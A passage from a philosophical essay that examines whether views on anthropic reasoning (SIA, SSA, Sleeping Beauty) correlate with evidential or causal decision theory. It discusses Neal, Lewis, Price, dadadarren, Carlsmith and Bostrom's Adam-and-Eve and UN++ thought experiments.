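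The machine in the creation example does not choose from a list of candidates. If a created person's evidence is that someone in her situation exists, that evidence has probability 1 whether the coin lands heads or tails, so she has nothing to update on. To get SIA's answer, she must also assume that *she* was more likely to exist if the machine made more people. This assumption is the second premise of the argument, and it has no counterpart in Newcomb's problem.

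The two disputes therefore concern different steps in a person's reasoning. Everyone accepts that one-boxing raises the probability of a full box, but people disagree about whether to use the raised probability when choosing. In the creation example, people disagree about whether the raised probability of tails is correct, though nobody would object to using it if it were.

The two cases also differ in which updates are possible. The player may learn that she took one box or that she took both, and her two possible posteriors average to her prior: ½ × 0.99 + ½ × 0.01 = ½. A person who learns that she exists can only become more confident of tails, because no one can learn that she does not exist and become more confident of heads.

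Russell (2020), in *Sleeping Beauty's Evidence*, argues that one-sided evidence of this kind is possible, though it may look suspicious. Suppose a woman would like to hear that she is popular but not that she is unpopular. She asks a friend who knows the truth to wake her tonight only if she is popular. If she wakes that night, she has good evidence that she is popular, and if she is unpopular, she sleeps on and learns nothing.

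Russell thinks Beauty's evidence works similarly. Suppose someone knows that she woke up today, that today is Monday or Tuesday, and that a fair coin has been tossed. The four combinations of day and outcome each have probability 1/4. She then learns that she does not wake on Tuesday if the coin lands heads. This rules out Tuesday with heads and leaves the other three combinations at 1/3 each, so her credence in heads is 1/3. Beauty knows all of these things, so halfers need to say what further evidence brings her back to 1/2. Russell leaves open whether she has any. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, argues similarly that Beauty has credence 1/2 in heads while dreaming, and that her credence falls below 1/2 when she updates on being woken by the researchers.

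If these arguments succeed, halfers have missed a piece of ordinary evidence. Neither argument relies on a view about how to value acts, so a causal decision theorist could accept both.

A halfer doesn't need to distrust evidence about herself in general, either. In *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Schwarz suggests that the answer depends on whether rationality imposes requirements that link a person's beliefs at different times. If it does, 1/2 is the most plausible answer, and if it doesn't, the answer is 1/3. In *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality* (2025), he asks how an agent who is bound to lose information should compensate. Someone who thinks that Beauty's Sunday beliefs still constrain her on Monday may be a halfer for that reason, and can hold either decision theory.

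### Neal's rule as a test case

The proposal conflates using all of one's evidence with giving weight to the fact that the evidence is about *oneself*. Neal's rule, full non-indexical conditioning, separates the two. Indexical information is information about which person, place or time is one's own. Under Neal's rule, a person conditions on every detail of her memories and experience, but only in the form "someone with exactly these memories exists", and ignores the fact that she is that person.

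Neal illustrates the rule with an experiment that has between 1 and 20 subjects, each number being equally likely. The subjects sit in separate rooms and toss a coin three times. One of them gets heads, tails, tails, and wonders how many subjects there are. The experimenters were more likely to recruit her for a larger experiment, in proportion to its size, so she should give n subjects a probability of n/210, which is 0.0048 for one subject and 0.0952 for twenty. If she reasoned only that *some* subject recorded this sequence, she would ignore her own recruitment, and the probability would go from 0.05 to 0.0093 for one subject and to 0.069 for twenty.

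Neal's rule gives these last figures without using the word "I". The subject knows that some recruit recorded that sequence and has her age, hair colour, schooling and taste in food. The chance that any one recruit matches the whole description is tiny, so the chance that at least one of n recruits does is very nearly proportional to n.

The same reasoning makes Beauty a thirder. Her two wakings after tails will differ in small ways: a fly on the wall may crawl up on Monday and down on Tuesday. Let ε be the chance that any given waking contains exactly the details she now notices. The chance that at least one waking contains them is ε if the coin landed heads and 1 − (1 − ε)², or 2ε − ε², if it landed tails. Her credence in heads is therefore

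$$P(\text{heads}\mid\text{some waking is like this})=\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+2\varepsilon-\varepsilon^2}=\frac{1}{3-\varepsilon}$$

In any realistic version of the story, ε is tiny and the answer is 1/3. If every waking were certain to be identical, ε would be 1 and the answer would be 1/2. In the creation example, Neal's rule favours tails by a factor of nearly a million, as long as the chance of any one person matching the description is far below one in a million. SIA reaches about the same factor by counting people, but Neal's rule derives it from ordinary likelihoods.

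Neal gets SIA's answers by discarding the fact that the evidence is about oneself. This counts against the proposal, because it shows that one can reach those answers without the premise that supposedly lies behind SIA. To get the halfer's answer, Neal has to add the assumption that each waking of Beauty has a unique "essence", and that Beauty conditions on having this one as well as on her memories. A second waking would have a different essence, so it would not make her evidence more likely, and her credence in heads stays at 1/2. On this reconstruction, halfers give more weight to facts about themselves than thirders do. Halfers need not accept the reconstruction, and Neal finds such essences contrived.

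Neal is also a counterexample to the claimed tendency. Few people insist as firmly on using all of one's evidence, and Neal gives SIA's answers in anthropics, yet Neal reasons causally about Newcomb's problem. Neal would find the argument for two-boxing convincing except that the predictor might be simulating the player, and the simulated player's choice might causally affect what is in the box.

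### Price's criticism of Lewis, and Lewis's halfing

If the proposal is right, Lewis, who was a halfer and a two-boxer, should have been unusually reluctant to let facts about himself change his probabilities, but his work on chance suggests otherwise. He held that people who know the objective chance of an event should normally have a credence equal to that chance. He made an exception for people with what he called inadmissible evidence, which is more direct information about how the event turns out, such as a glimpse in a crystal ball. He thought they should follow that evidence instead of the chance.

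Price argues that this exception conflicts with Lewis's causal decision theory. In his example, God offers a player a free bet on a fair coin. A correct bet on heads pays $100, a correct bet on tails pays $50, and a wrong bet pays nothing. Satan, who is truthful and has a crystal ball, adds that when this player bets, the coin lands tails about 99 per cent of the time.

| | Value using the chances | Value using Satan's information |
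|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | $50 | $1 |
| Bet on tails | $25 | $49.50 |

Under Lewis's policy on inadmissible evidence, a player who has to bet should bet on tails. Now suppose that she may also decline. Satan's information is then about what the coin does *if* she bets. That is news that one of her acts would bring, which Lewis's decision theory excludes. Her probability for heads returns to 1/2, and heads looks like the better bet. But it would be strange if the option of refusing free money changed which bet she should make. Lewis must accept this result, abandon his policy on inadmissible evidence when she has to bet, or abandon his decision theory when she doesn't.

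Lewis knew that cases with foreknowledge of chance events were difficult, and wrote that he had no firm views about them. Price finds this unsatisfactory because Newcomb's problem is also an extraordinary case, and Lewis had very firm views about it.

Lewis's answer to Sleeping Beauty relies on the same exception. In his 2001 reply to Elga, he defended her credence of 2/3 after she learns it is Monday by saying that she has received evidence about the future: that she is not now in it. A fact about Beauty's own position in time overrides a known chance. Cozic reports in *Imaging and Sleeping Beauty* that Lewis's only reason for saying 1/2 on waking was that she learns nothing relevant to the coin. That reason is much narrower than a general refusal to use facts about one's own position.

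Price's criticism makes Lewis's combination of views look less like the product of a single attitude, though it does not show that Lewis was wrong about Beauty. Lewis let evidence override chance but not causation. If he had removed the conflict by giving up CDT, he would have been an evidential halfer, which is what Briggs recommends. If he had instead always followed the chances, Beauty's credence in heads would be 1/2 on learning that it is Monday, and by Elga's argument it would have to be 1/3 before that. He would then have been a causal thirder, which Briggs also recommends, unless he gave up the usual rule for updating and became a double-halfer.

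Price would remove the conflict by redefining causation. He proposes that B depends causally on A if an expert agent, deciding whether to bring about A, would treat doing so as evidence for B. Taking one box then counts as causing the box to be full, and both decision theories recommend it. Both also permit smoking in the gene example, because an agent who reasons properly about her own choice will not treat it as evidence about her genes. Anyone who accepted this would have no reason to think that SIA favours EDT over CDT, since the two theories would give the same advice in these cases.

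### A possible link between halfing and causal decision theory

Cozic's paper suggests a different premise, which might connect the other two views. When a person conditions on a piece of information, she rules out the possibilities in which it is false and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Under imaging, a rule Lewis introduced in 1976, she instead moves the probability of each excluded possibility to the most similar one in which the information is true.

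Imaging, which is one way of stating CDT, moves the probability of each excluded possibility to the most similar one that remains. When the undecided player imagines taking one box, the probability of "full, and I take both" moves to "full, and I take one", and likewise for an empty box, so the probability of a full box stays at 1/2. Cozic applies the same rule to Beauty when she learns that it is Monday. The 1/4 probability of "tails and Tuesday" moves to "tails and Monday", and heads keeps its 1/2, as double-halfers say it should.

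| | Conditioning | Imaging |
|---|---|---|
| Box full, if she takes one box | 0.99 | 1/2 |
| Heads, after learning that it is Monday (starting from 1/2) | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Someone who used imaging for everything would thus be a double-halfer and a two-boxer, which puts her in the SSA and CDT cell if one classes double-halfers with SSA. But causal decision theorists use imaging, if at all, only to suppose that they perform an act. They condition when they learn something, as the player does before pricing her ticket. Cozic recommends imaging when a person receives information about a change in her situation, but concedes that it is debatable whether Beauty's news on Monday is of that kind. Lewis, who introduced imaging and defended CDT, got his figure of 2/3 by conditioning.

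### A shared disposition

A defender of the proposal could grant that no premise entails both SIA and EDT and say that the link is psychological. Some people readily see themselves from the outside, as products of the world whose existence and behaviour are evidence about it. They might find both views attractive without deriving either from the other, and the missing premise about valuing acts might seem obvious to them.

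Such a disposition may exist, but it would not separate supporters of SIA from supporters of SSA. People who treat their birth rank as evidence of how long humanity will last should have it too. John Leslie, who defends the Doomsday Argument and takes one box, fits this disposition well, although he is an exception to the claimed cluster. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, which combines EDT with either SIA or a broad form of SSA, is another such case. If the disposition exists, evidential decision theorists should be more common among people who update strongly on facts about themselves, whichever rule they use, and rarer among double-halfers with a minimal reference class. Lewis does not fit this pattern, since he updated on its being Monday and took both boxes.

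Other habits of thought could produce the opposite correlation. Neal tests anthropic reasoning by asking whether a companion with the same information would agree. As a precedent, Neal cites Robert Nozick's discussion of Newcomb's problem, in which a friend can see into the opaque box. For Sleeping Beauty, the companion is a Prince. The researchers wake him on both days, however the coin lands, and erase his memory of Monday too. When he wakes and finds Beauty awake beside him, he reasons that this had a 1/2 chance of happening if the coin landed heads and was certain if it landed tails. His credence in heads is therefore 1/3, and Beauty, who knows everything he knows, has little reason to disagree.

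The two tests differ slightly, because Nozick's friend knows more than the player, while the Prince knows no more than Beauty. Still, the Prince agrees with thirders and the friend agrees with two-boxers, so a person who likes to check her reasoning against an onlooker's could easily come to accept both SIA and CDT.

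## Two other proposed common assumptions: point of view and possible people

Someone who checks her reasoning against an onlooker's assumes that the two should agree. The pseudonymous LessWrong author dadadarren rejects that assumption and thinks it causes the paradoxes in both anthropic reasoning and decision theory. In dadadarren's view, called perspective-based reasoning, a person may think about her situation from the inside, as the one in it, or from the outside, as one object among others. Each way of thinking is sound, but she must not combine them in a single argument.

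### "I" as a starting point

In *Anthropic Reasoning and Perspective-Based Arguments* (2020), dadadarren compares a point of view to a set of axioms. Just as a proof in one geometry can't use theorems from another, an argument can't combine conclusions reached from different points of view. A person knows from her own point of view which person she is, and nothing explains this. From an outside point of view, all people are equivalent, so anyone who singles one out must explain how he chose her.

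In *Don't Use the "God's-Eye View" in Anthropic Problems*, dadadarren (2021) argues that SIA and SSA reasoners mix the outside and inside views. They treat a whole class of people alike, which requires the outside view, and then ask which of them is "I", which makes sense only from the inside. To connect the two views, they imagine that "I" was drawn at random. In dadadarren's view, no such draw took place, and SIA and SSA reasoners differ only over what they imagine "I" was drawn from.

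*The First-Person Perspective Is Not A Random Sample* (2022) illustrates this with a story. An alien splits a sleeping person down the middle and completes each half with a perfect copy of the other. L wakes up with the original left half, and R with the original right. On dadadarren's view, there is no probability, from either person's own point of view, that she is L, though most people would say it is 1/2. If she went through this every night and recorded how often she was L, nothing would make that fraction approach a half, even though half of all the copies ever made would be Ls.

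This still allows some probabilities about oneself. If a machine creates 100 people and then assigns them at random to 100 numbered rooms, each has a 1 per cent chance of being in room 53. But if it creates one person in each room, the question "How likely am I to be in room 53?" has no answer.

On this view, Beauty is a double-halfer. Her reasoning starts from her own existence, so she learns nothing from waking up, and her credence in heads stays at 1/2. It stays at 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday, because "today is Monday" never had a probability. The Doomsday Argument and the presumptuous philosopher's argument also fail.

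In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) defends a related view. Adlam calls uncertainty about one's location "pure" when all the candidate locations are in the same possible world. Someone who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is doesn't have pure uncertainty, since she wakes at a different time in each world she is considering, and facts about sleep are evidence about which world is actual. But suppose a man learns that a perfect duplicate of him now exists. No physical process put him in one body rather than the other, so Adlam thinks that any consistent way of dividing his credence is as rational as any other. Adlam also thinks that the double-halfer's answer follows.

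It follows only with a further rule. Suppose Beauty gives heads 1/2 on waking, "tails and Monday" a credence of x, and "tails and Tuesday" the rest. If she updates in the usual way on its being Monday, she gets

$$P(\text{heads}\mid\text{Monday})=\frac{1/2}{1/2+x}$$

An even split, with x = 1/4, gives Lewis's 2/3. She stays at 1/2 only if x = 1/2, which means she was already sure that, if the coin landed tails, it was Monday. To be a double-halfer with any other split, she must also hold that news about *where* she is in a world can't change her credence about *which* world is actual. By refusing to assign x, dadadarren avoids this calculation, but then needs another account of how Beauty should respond to the news.

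### What one should do and what one would do

dadadarren's *Perspective Based Reasoning Could Absolve CDT* (2023) treats Newcomb's problem the same way. It compares the predictor studying the player to someone studying a Plinko board, in which a ball bounces down through pegs. The observer may be able to say where the ball will land, but nobody thinks the board decides. Viewed from the outside, there is likewise a fact about what the player *would* do, but the question of what she *should* do doesn't arise. One can still ask what sort of player would do best, and the answer is one who takes one box.

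From the inside, the player is making a choice and the contents of the boxes are fixed, so she should take both. Critics of CDT complain that its followers leave the decision-maker out of their model of the world, but dadadarren thinks someone reasoning from the inside should do exactly that. If the player can bind herself before the predictor studies her, she makes the choice outside the part of her life that he analyses, and a causal decision theorist will commit to one box.

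This account has trouble with the predictor's record, which a player on the inside is supposed to regard as a mere statistic. In dadadarren's example, 90 per cent of people take one box and the predictor always guesses one box. The opaque box is therefore always full, so one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,001,000, and an evidential decision theorist takes both boxes as well. The example favours two-boxing because it removes the connection between act and prediction, which is what the dispute between the two theories is about. In the usual problem, the predictor is also right about nearly all the two-boxers.

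An evidential decision theorist can also start from the inside. In Huttegger's models of deliberation, an agent who examines her own beliefs and desires breaks the correlation between her act and the state of the world, and EDT and CDT then recommend the same act. But when the correlation survives, an evidential decision theorist seems to mix the two points of view. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out that acting in a certain way may make an agent see herself as a certain type of person, and so change what she expects of others who are like her or who are judging her. An evidential decision theorist uses that information while she is still choosing.

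The outside view doesn't lead to EDT either. A designer who would build agents to one-box in Newcomb's problem would also build them to smoke in the smoking case, because the design doesn't affect whether they have the harmful gene. Functional decision theory recommends the same two choices.

### Objections to the separation

The most searching objections come from a commenter called benjamincosman, who asks what a newly split copy would do if offered a bet. She can say "I am L" and receive $1,000 if she is right, or say "I am not L" and receive $999 if she is right. If both are equally likely, the first answer is worth 50 cents more on average. Now suppose two splits have produced four copies, and she bets on whether she is one particular copy. If she is equally likely to be any of the four, "yes" is worth $250 on average and "no" is worth $749.25. In reply, dadadarren says that neither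 answer is better for her and that "yes" saves effort. The four copies would win $2,997 between them if they all said no and $1,000 if they all said yes, but dadadarren regards maximizing the group's winnings as a different goal from maximizing her own.

Few people would find "yes" as good as "no" here, and a variation makes the position look stranger. The experimenter builds one machine that pays $1,000 for pressing "I am L" and another that pays $999 for pressing "I am not L". He puts the first in front of L and the second in front of R. According to dadadarren, neither copy yet has a reason to prefer one button to the other. The experimenter then tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the machines, and the result is "don't swap". Dadadarren agrees that each copy should now press "I am L", because a random process has assigned the machines, even though they are exactly where they were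 before the toss.

The line between the two kinds of room assignment is also hard to draw. benjamincosman describes procedures that fall between creating people directly in their rooms and creating them first, then shuffling them. In the middle one, a computer writes a description of each future person, shuffles the descriptions, and then creates people from them. dadadarren concedes that whether this gives anyone a 1 per cent chance of being in room 53 depends on whether a person can identify herself with a description that existed before she did.

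JBlack, commenting on dadadarren's 2021 post, has a more general worry. Everything a person has observed is part of her history, so if facts about who she is need no explanation, it's hard to see what does.

An obvious objection in Newcomb's problem is that the player and the outsider will see the same box opened, so if she takes both and the opaque one is empty, the outsider seems to have been proved right. According to dadadarren, the two disagree only about what would have happened otherwise. She thinks taking only the opaque box would have left her with nothing, and he thinks a one-boxing player would have found it full. This answer is coherent, but a causal decision theorist could give the player's half of it without any theory of perspectives.

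### Possible people

A different candidate comes from the stories that Carlsmith (2021), in *SIA > SSA, part 1*, uses to make sense of the two rules. In the story for SIA, a person was once one of a great many possible people in a hat, all of whom would have had her evidence. God draws out as many as the world is to contain. If the hat holds N possible people and world w needs n of them, her chance of existing in w is n/N. On finding that she exists, she therefore weights each world by

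$$P(w)\times\frac{n_w}{N}\propto P(w)\times n_w$$

which is SIA. In the story for SSA, God was going to create her whatever happened, and then gave her a random place among the r members of her reference class. Her existence has probability 1 in every world that contains anyone with her evidence, and her chance of having that evidence is n/r:

$$P(w)\times 1\times\frac{n_w}{r_w}$$

The first story supplies something that the argument from evidential weight had to assume, namely a reason why *she* was more likely to exist if there were more people like her. Carlsmith is not very fond of it, though. If the hat is infinite, her chance of being drawn in any finite world is zero. He also considers treating her as a random pick from everyone who *might* exist, weighted by how likely each is to exist. Beauty's credence in heads then falls to 1/3, but now the tails wakings look twice as likely to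 exist as the heads one. If she reweights on that basis she gets 1/5, then 1/9, and after k rounds

$$P(\text{heads})=\frac{1}{1+2^k}$$

Something has to stop her after the first round, but the story includes nothing that would. One commenter on Carlsmith's post adds that "people I could have been" is a made-up category, much like a reference class, since someone has to decide whether it includes brains in jars and computer programs. Another asks what difference would remain between SIA and SSA if everything possible existed, since nobody would then be merely possible.

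SSA's story is odd too. Suppose the coin lands tails and God creates a million people, including Alice and Bob. Each reasons that they would have existed on heads too. But God would have created only one person on heads, and it might have been Cheryl. An SSA reasoner can reply that she doesn't know how the coin landed, but she does exist, so if it in fact landed heads, she exists in a heads world. She is making no claim about what *would* have happened.

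The two sides of this exchange read "if" in different ways, and the same difference divides decision theorists. The complaint about Alice and Bob concerns what would have been the case had the coin landed differently, which is the kind of question causal decision theorists ask about acts. In reply, the SSA reasoner supposes that the coin did land heads and asks what follows, much as an evidential decision theorist supposes that she does take one box. If the analogy supports any pairing, it supports SIA with CDT and SSA with EDT, which does not match the claimed cluster. The analogy is loose, however, because an SIA reasoner can avoid talking about what would have happened and simply start with a prior on which her existence is more likely given tails.

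EDT needs a similar thought about acts that one might not have performed, but so does causal decision theory. An evidential decision theorist has to work out how good the news of each act would be, including the acts she will reject. The LessWrong post *Decision theory*, which uses Judea Pearl's causal diagrams, describes a causal decision theorist as setting the node for her action to each possible value in turn and working out the consequences.

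CDT does not need the opposite thought either. The counterpart of "I would have existed anyway" is "I was equally likely to take one box whatever the predictor forecast", or P(A|K) = P(A). A player who believed this would get no evidence about the forecast from her act, so she would take both boxes under either theory.

Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with a comparison that seems closer, between SIA and the total view in population ethics, which gives full weight to the happiness of people who will exist only if someone creates them. A person who thinks that others neglect merely possible people might be drawn to both views, but this gives her no reason to accept EDT. David Lewis, who held that merely possible people are as real as anyone else, was a halfer about Sleeping Beauty and favored taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

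### The combinations each assumption predicts

| Assumption | Bearing on anthropics | Bearing on acts | Combination favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about oneself are evidence | Congenial to SIA and to SSA with a broad class | Congenial to EDT | Either rule with EDT |
| The inside and outside views must stay apart | Excludes SIA and SSA; gives double-halving with a further rule | Two boxes, unless one can commit beforehand | SSA with CDT, if double-halfers count as SSA reasoners |
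| The two views may be mixed | Allows SIA and SSA | Allows EDT | None in particular |
| I might not have existed | Entails SIA, given the random draw | None | SIA with either theory |
| I would have existed anyway | Entails SSA, given a random place in the class | None | SSA with either theory |

Keeping the two points of view apart could explain at most the SSA and CDT half of the claimed cluster, and only by counting people who reject SSA. A commenter on Carlsmith's post says that most halfers do not support SSA. If the two-boxing halfers people have in mind are mostly double-halfers, many of them might share a refusal to mix points of view. Double-halfers would then be likely to take both boxes more often than Lewisian halfers do. The PhilPapers survey can't test this, since its question about Beauty offered only one-third and one-half. A follow-up question about Beauty's credence after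 she learns that it is Monday would separate the two groups.

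## How self-sampling gives strange advice when joined to evidential decision theory

None of the assumptions considered so far gives someone who accepts SSA much reason to accept CDT, but she may still have a practical reason. In some cases, SSA and EDT together recommend acts that almost everyone finds absurd, and she can avoid this advice by giving up EDT. These cases grew out of the Doomsday Argument.

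### The Doomsday Argument

Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, compares two hypotheses about how many humans there will ever be: 200 billion or 200 trillion. About 60 billion lived before us, by his count. Suppose that a person has thought about asteroids, nuclear war and other threats, and gives the smaller total a probability of only 5 per cent. Under SSA, with all humans as the reference class, her chance of having exactly her place in the sequence is one in 200 billion if the total is small and one in 200 trillion if it is large. Her place is 1,000 times more likely on the first hypothesis, so

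$$P(\text{small}\mid\text{her place})=\frac{0.05\times 1000}{0.05\times 1000+0.95}\approx 0.98$$

She has gone from 5 to 98 per cent without learning anything new about asteroids or war.

SIA exactly cancels this shift and leaves her at 5 per cent, because it makes her 1,000 times more likely to exist if there are 1,000 times as many people. Ken Olum defends this reply in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, arguing that we should treat possible observers like actual ones, and credits the idea to Dennis Dieks. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* finds the arguments for SIA flawed or inconclusive, and concludes that opponents of the Doomsday Argument need a different reply.

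Nobody who hears the Doomsday Argument can do much about the size of the human population. Bostrom's next cases are about people who can.

### Adam, Eve and the deer

Adam and Eve are the only people who have ever lived. They know that if they have a child, God will expel them from Eden and they will have billions of descendants. Adam is tired of hunting, so the couple firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave, and Adam waits for the deer instead of hunting.

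Suppose the ordinary chance of such a deer is one in a million, and a child would bring the total number of people to two billion. (Bostrom suggests one in ten thousand for the deer, which makes the result more extreme.) If the deer comes, there will only ever be two people, so Adam was certain to be among the first two. If it doesn't, his chance of being among the first two was one in a billion. Under SSA, with everyone in the reference class, his credence in the deer once they have made the resolution is

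$$\frac{10^{-6}\times 1}{10^{-6}\times 1+(1-10^{-6})\times 10^{-9}}\approx 0.999$$

If they make no resolution and plan no children, the deer doesn't affect how many people there will be, and his credence stays at one in a million.

Now let a deer be worth 10 units of utility to the couple, and let expulsion cost them 1,000. EDT uses the probability of a deer given each act:

$$V(\text{resolve})\approx 0.999\times 10-0.001\times 1000\approx 9$$

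$$V(\text{don't})=0.000001\times 10=0.00001$$

So EDT recommends the resolution as a way of getting a deer. A causal decision theorist notes that the resolution has no influence on any deer, and uses the same credence p for both acts:

$$U(\text{resolve})=10p-1000(1-p)$$

$$U(\text{don't})=10p$$

Resolving scores 1000(1 − p) lower than refusing, so she refuses unless she is certain the deer is coming. The argument is the same as the one for taking both boxes. Either a deer is on its way or it isn't, and resolving only adds a risk of exile.

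Adopting CDT does not change the credence. If the couple make the resolution anyway, a causal decision theorist who accepts SSA will expect the deer just as confidently as an evidential one.

SIA doesn't produce the odd credence. Two people are in the couple's situation whether or not the deer comes, so that number gives no reason to expect the deer. EDT then values the resolution at about −1,000.

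| | Credence in the deer, given the resolution | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, class of all people | 99.9% | Resolve | Don't resolve |
| SIA | 0.0001% | Don't resolve | Don't resolve |

An SSA reasoner can therefore escape the advice by adopting CDT, while an SIA reasoner can keep EDT without paying this price. (SSA with a minimal reference class is also safe here, because the descendants are never in the class.)

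EDT's advice also depends on the couple's values. It gives the bad advice to a couple who mind leaving Eden but are fairly indifferent to what happens to their descendants. In Bostrom's story the descendants will be miserable. If Adam and Eve cared about each of them as much as about themselves, a one-in-a-thousand chance of two billion miserable lives would be as bad as two million such lives for certain, which would outweigh the benefit of a deer. Planning for more descendants wouldn't help, because the chance of having to produce them falls only about as fast as their number rises.

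The same trick works on past events. In another of Bostrom's stories, Adam shuffles a deck of cards, and he and Eve later resolve to have a child unless the queen of spades is on top. If having a child would again lead to two billion people, SSA gives odds of nearly 20 million to one that the queen is on top. *An Argument for the Non-Arbitrary Existence Hypothesis using Anthropic Reasoning* (2020) applies the trick to mathematics. A couple who know pi to two decimal places resolve to have a child unless the fifth decimal place is 7. Before they work out the digit, SSA makes them almost certain that it is 7, when it is actually 9.

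### A gap in the protection

In the deer case, CDT gives the sensible answer whatever the couple's credence is, but it is less reliable when the act can cause what they fear.

In Bostrom's first story, Adam and Eve want to sleep together but don't want a child, and the ordinary chance of pregnancy is about 1/2. A serpent argues that if Eve conceives, they will have been the first two of billions of people, which is extremely unlikely, so the risk must be below one in a billion. An evidential decision theorist who accepts SSA will find this argument reassuring.

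A causal Eve needs her credence that sleeping with Adam *would* lead to a child. Suppose this depends on facts about her body that are already fixed but unknown to her. SSA all but eliminates the possibility that she sleeps with him and conceives, and leaves the others alone. If e is the probability that she would otherwise give to sleeping with him, then

$$P(\text{she would conceive})\approx\frac{1-e}{2-e}$$

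Eve's credence that sex would make her pregnant is 1/2 if she is sure she will abstain, 1/3 if she thinks she is equally likely to abstain or give in, and close to zero if she is nearly sure she will give in. So if she expects to follow the serpent's advice, she has a causal reason to follow it.

The answer changes if conception is objectively chancy. Lewis's dependency hypotheses include objective chances, so the relevant one gives pregnancy a chance of 1/2, and SSA doesn't alter that. John Leslie, the one-boxing defender of the Doomsday Argument, denies that Eve should ignore the risk. Bostrom reports that Leslie thinks the reasoning works smoothly only if the relevant part of the future is as good as determined. Bostrom replies that determinism is irrelevant to whether SSA applies. Even if Bostrom is right about Eve's credence, whether conception is chancy or determined affects what she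 should do on Lewis's version of CDT.

### Whether Adam has magical powers

If Adam repeats his trick, SSA tells him to expect a deer every morning that he makes the resolution, although he has to promise more descendants each time (about 10<sup>40</sup> for ten deer). In *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, Bostrom argues that Adam would be mistaken to infer "anomalous causation" and think that his resolution makes the deer appear. The resolution is a sign of the deer, as a falling barometer is a sign of rain.

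Bostrom goes further and says that the deer would almost certainly not have come if Adam had made the resolution. He uses a simplified version of Lewis's method, which considers the possible world where Adam makes the resolution but which is otherwise most like ours in its laws and in its history up to that point. In that world the deer are where they would have been anyway and the usual laws hold, so none limps past the cave, even though Adam is rational to expect one.

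Adam can follow this argument but can't use it, because it relies on our knowledge that many people came after him. If he knew that we existed, he would be certain that the resolution would fail, since in the story we exist only if he has a child.

Bostrom adds that any method of reasoning from probabilities misleads a few unlucky users. He compares Adam to a prisoner in a dungeon with 100 cells, 90 of them blue on the outside and ten red. If every prisoner follows SSA and bets that his own cell is blue, 90 win. This defense is weaker in Adam's case, because the ten losers have the same evidence as 90 winners, while only Eve shares Adam's evidence, and she is wrong too. Bostrom himself says that the overall effect of everyone using SSA is harder to assess in Adam's case.

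### A world government and a lonely scientist

We will never be in Adam's position, but people might one day be in a similar one. In Bostrom's UN++ story, a powerful and stable world government learns in 2100 that a series of gamma-ray bursts may damage human settlements without destroying them. Each burst has a 90 per cent chance of happening. The government resolves that for each burst that happens, it will build enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans who will ever have lived by m. If m is 1,000, SSA with all humans in the class reduces the probability of each burst from 90 to about 0.9 per cent:

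$$\frac{0.9/1000}{0.9/1000+0.1}\approx 0.009$$

With ten possible bursts, the probability that none happens rises from one in ten billion to about 91 per cent.

According to Bostrom, non-causal decision theories would recommend the plan if the bursts are bad enough. Causal theories would reject it, unless a run of failed bursts counts as causation. Some theories of causation might count a long enough run of coincidences as causal. On such a theory, officials who expect to adopt the plan have reason to think they can prevent the bursts, and so have a causal reason to adopt it. Officials who expect to reject the plan have no such reason, so officials should do whatever they initially guess they will do.

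So to avoid the strange advice, the SSA reasoner needs an ordinary view of causation as well as CDT. On Huw Price's view, an act causes whatever an expert agent would treat it as evidence for. If she held that view and experts used SSA, CDT would not help her avoid the advice.

Bostrom thinks that SSA reasoners should regard the situation as astronomically unlikely to arise. If it did, either a string of remarkable coincidences would follow or the officials would turn out to be among the very first of an immense number of humans, and both have a tiny probability under SSA. This makes the case less worrying in practice, but it doesn't help officials who find themselves in it.

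The Quantum Joe thought experiment shows how far credences under SSA can differ from known physical chances. Joe is the only observer who has ever existed. He builds a device with a one-in-ten chance of displaying a zero, and connects it to a machine that will make 10,000 clones of him if it displays anything else. If it displays a zero, there will never be any other observers. Under SSA the odds in favour of a zero are 0.1 to 0.9/10,001, or about 1,100 to 1, so Joe is about 99.9 per cent confident that the device will display a zero, even though he knows the chance is 10 per cent.

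Bostrom thinks that Joe's knowledge of his own place among observers is inadmissible evidence, so Joe can depart from the known chance without breaking Lewis's rule about chances. Lewis defended Beauty's credence of 2/3 in heads, after she learns it is Monday, in the same way.

CDT stops Joe from connecting the cloning machine as a way of getting a zero, but it leaves a problem about betting once the machine is connected. Suppose someone then offers him a bet on the display. The bet can't affect the outcome, so if he holds his credence fixed, he will stake $1,000 on a zero to win $1. If he instead uses the chances in Lewis's dependency hypotheses, he will refuse. Price's example of Satan and the coin raised the same conflict.

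### Carlsmith's puppy

Joe Carlsmith thinks these expectations count seriously against SSA, whether or not anyone calls them causal. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a puppy, and the only person in the world can't reach the puppy. She has a button that will create a trillion more people, and she commits to pressing it unless the boulder swerves. Under SSA, she should now expect the boulder to swerve. Carlsmith calls this something like telekinesis, and finds it much harder to believe than SIA's armchair cosmology. He adds that if she also accepts EDT, she will pay perhaps $100 for access to the button. A causal decision theorist sees no use for the button except to manage her own expectations.

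Carlsmith doubts that resolving to create people would work, but he doesn't object to evidential reasoning as such. If a nearly infallible predictor had put a force field around the puppy after foreseeing that she would press a button, he would want her to press it.

One difference between the two cases is that anyone can check the track record of Newcomb's predictor. But an outsider who surveyed a million possible worlds, each with its own Adam and Eve making the resolution, would expect to see only one deer.

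Nobody could build up a track record for the effect by putting a million Edens in the same world, because it occurs only when nobody else is around to check it. The couples would know about the other populations, which would also belong to the reference class. One more deer would hardly change the total number of people, so SSA would leave each couple's credence that a deer will appear at about one in a million.

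This also answers a commenter on *Anthropic paradoxes transposed into Anthropic Decision Theory*, who says that the serpent's victims are making a demonstrable mistake. The commenter replaces the 50 per cent chance of pregnancy with two copies of the couple, one of which will conceive, and points out that someone could be certain of taking money from them if they kept making the same decisions. But a couple who knew about the copies would put their own risk of pregnancy at 1/2 under SSA and would decide differently.

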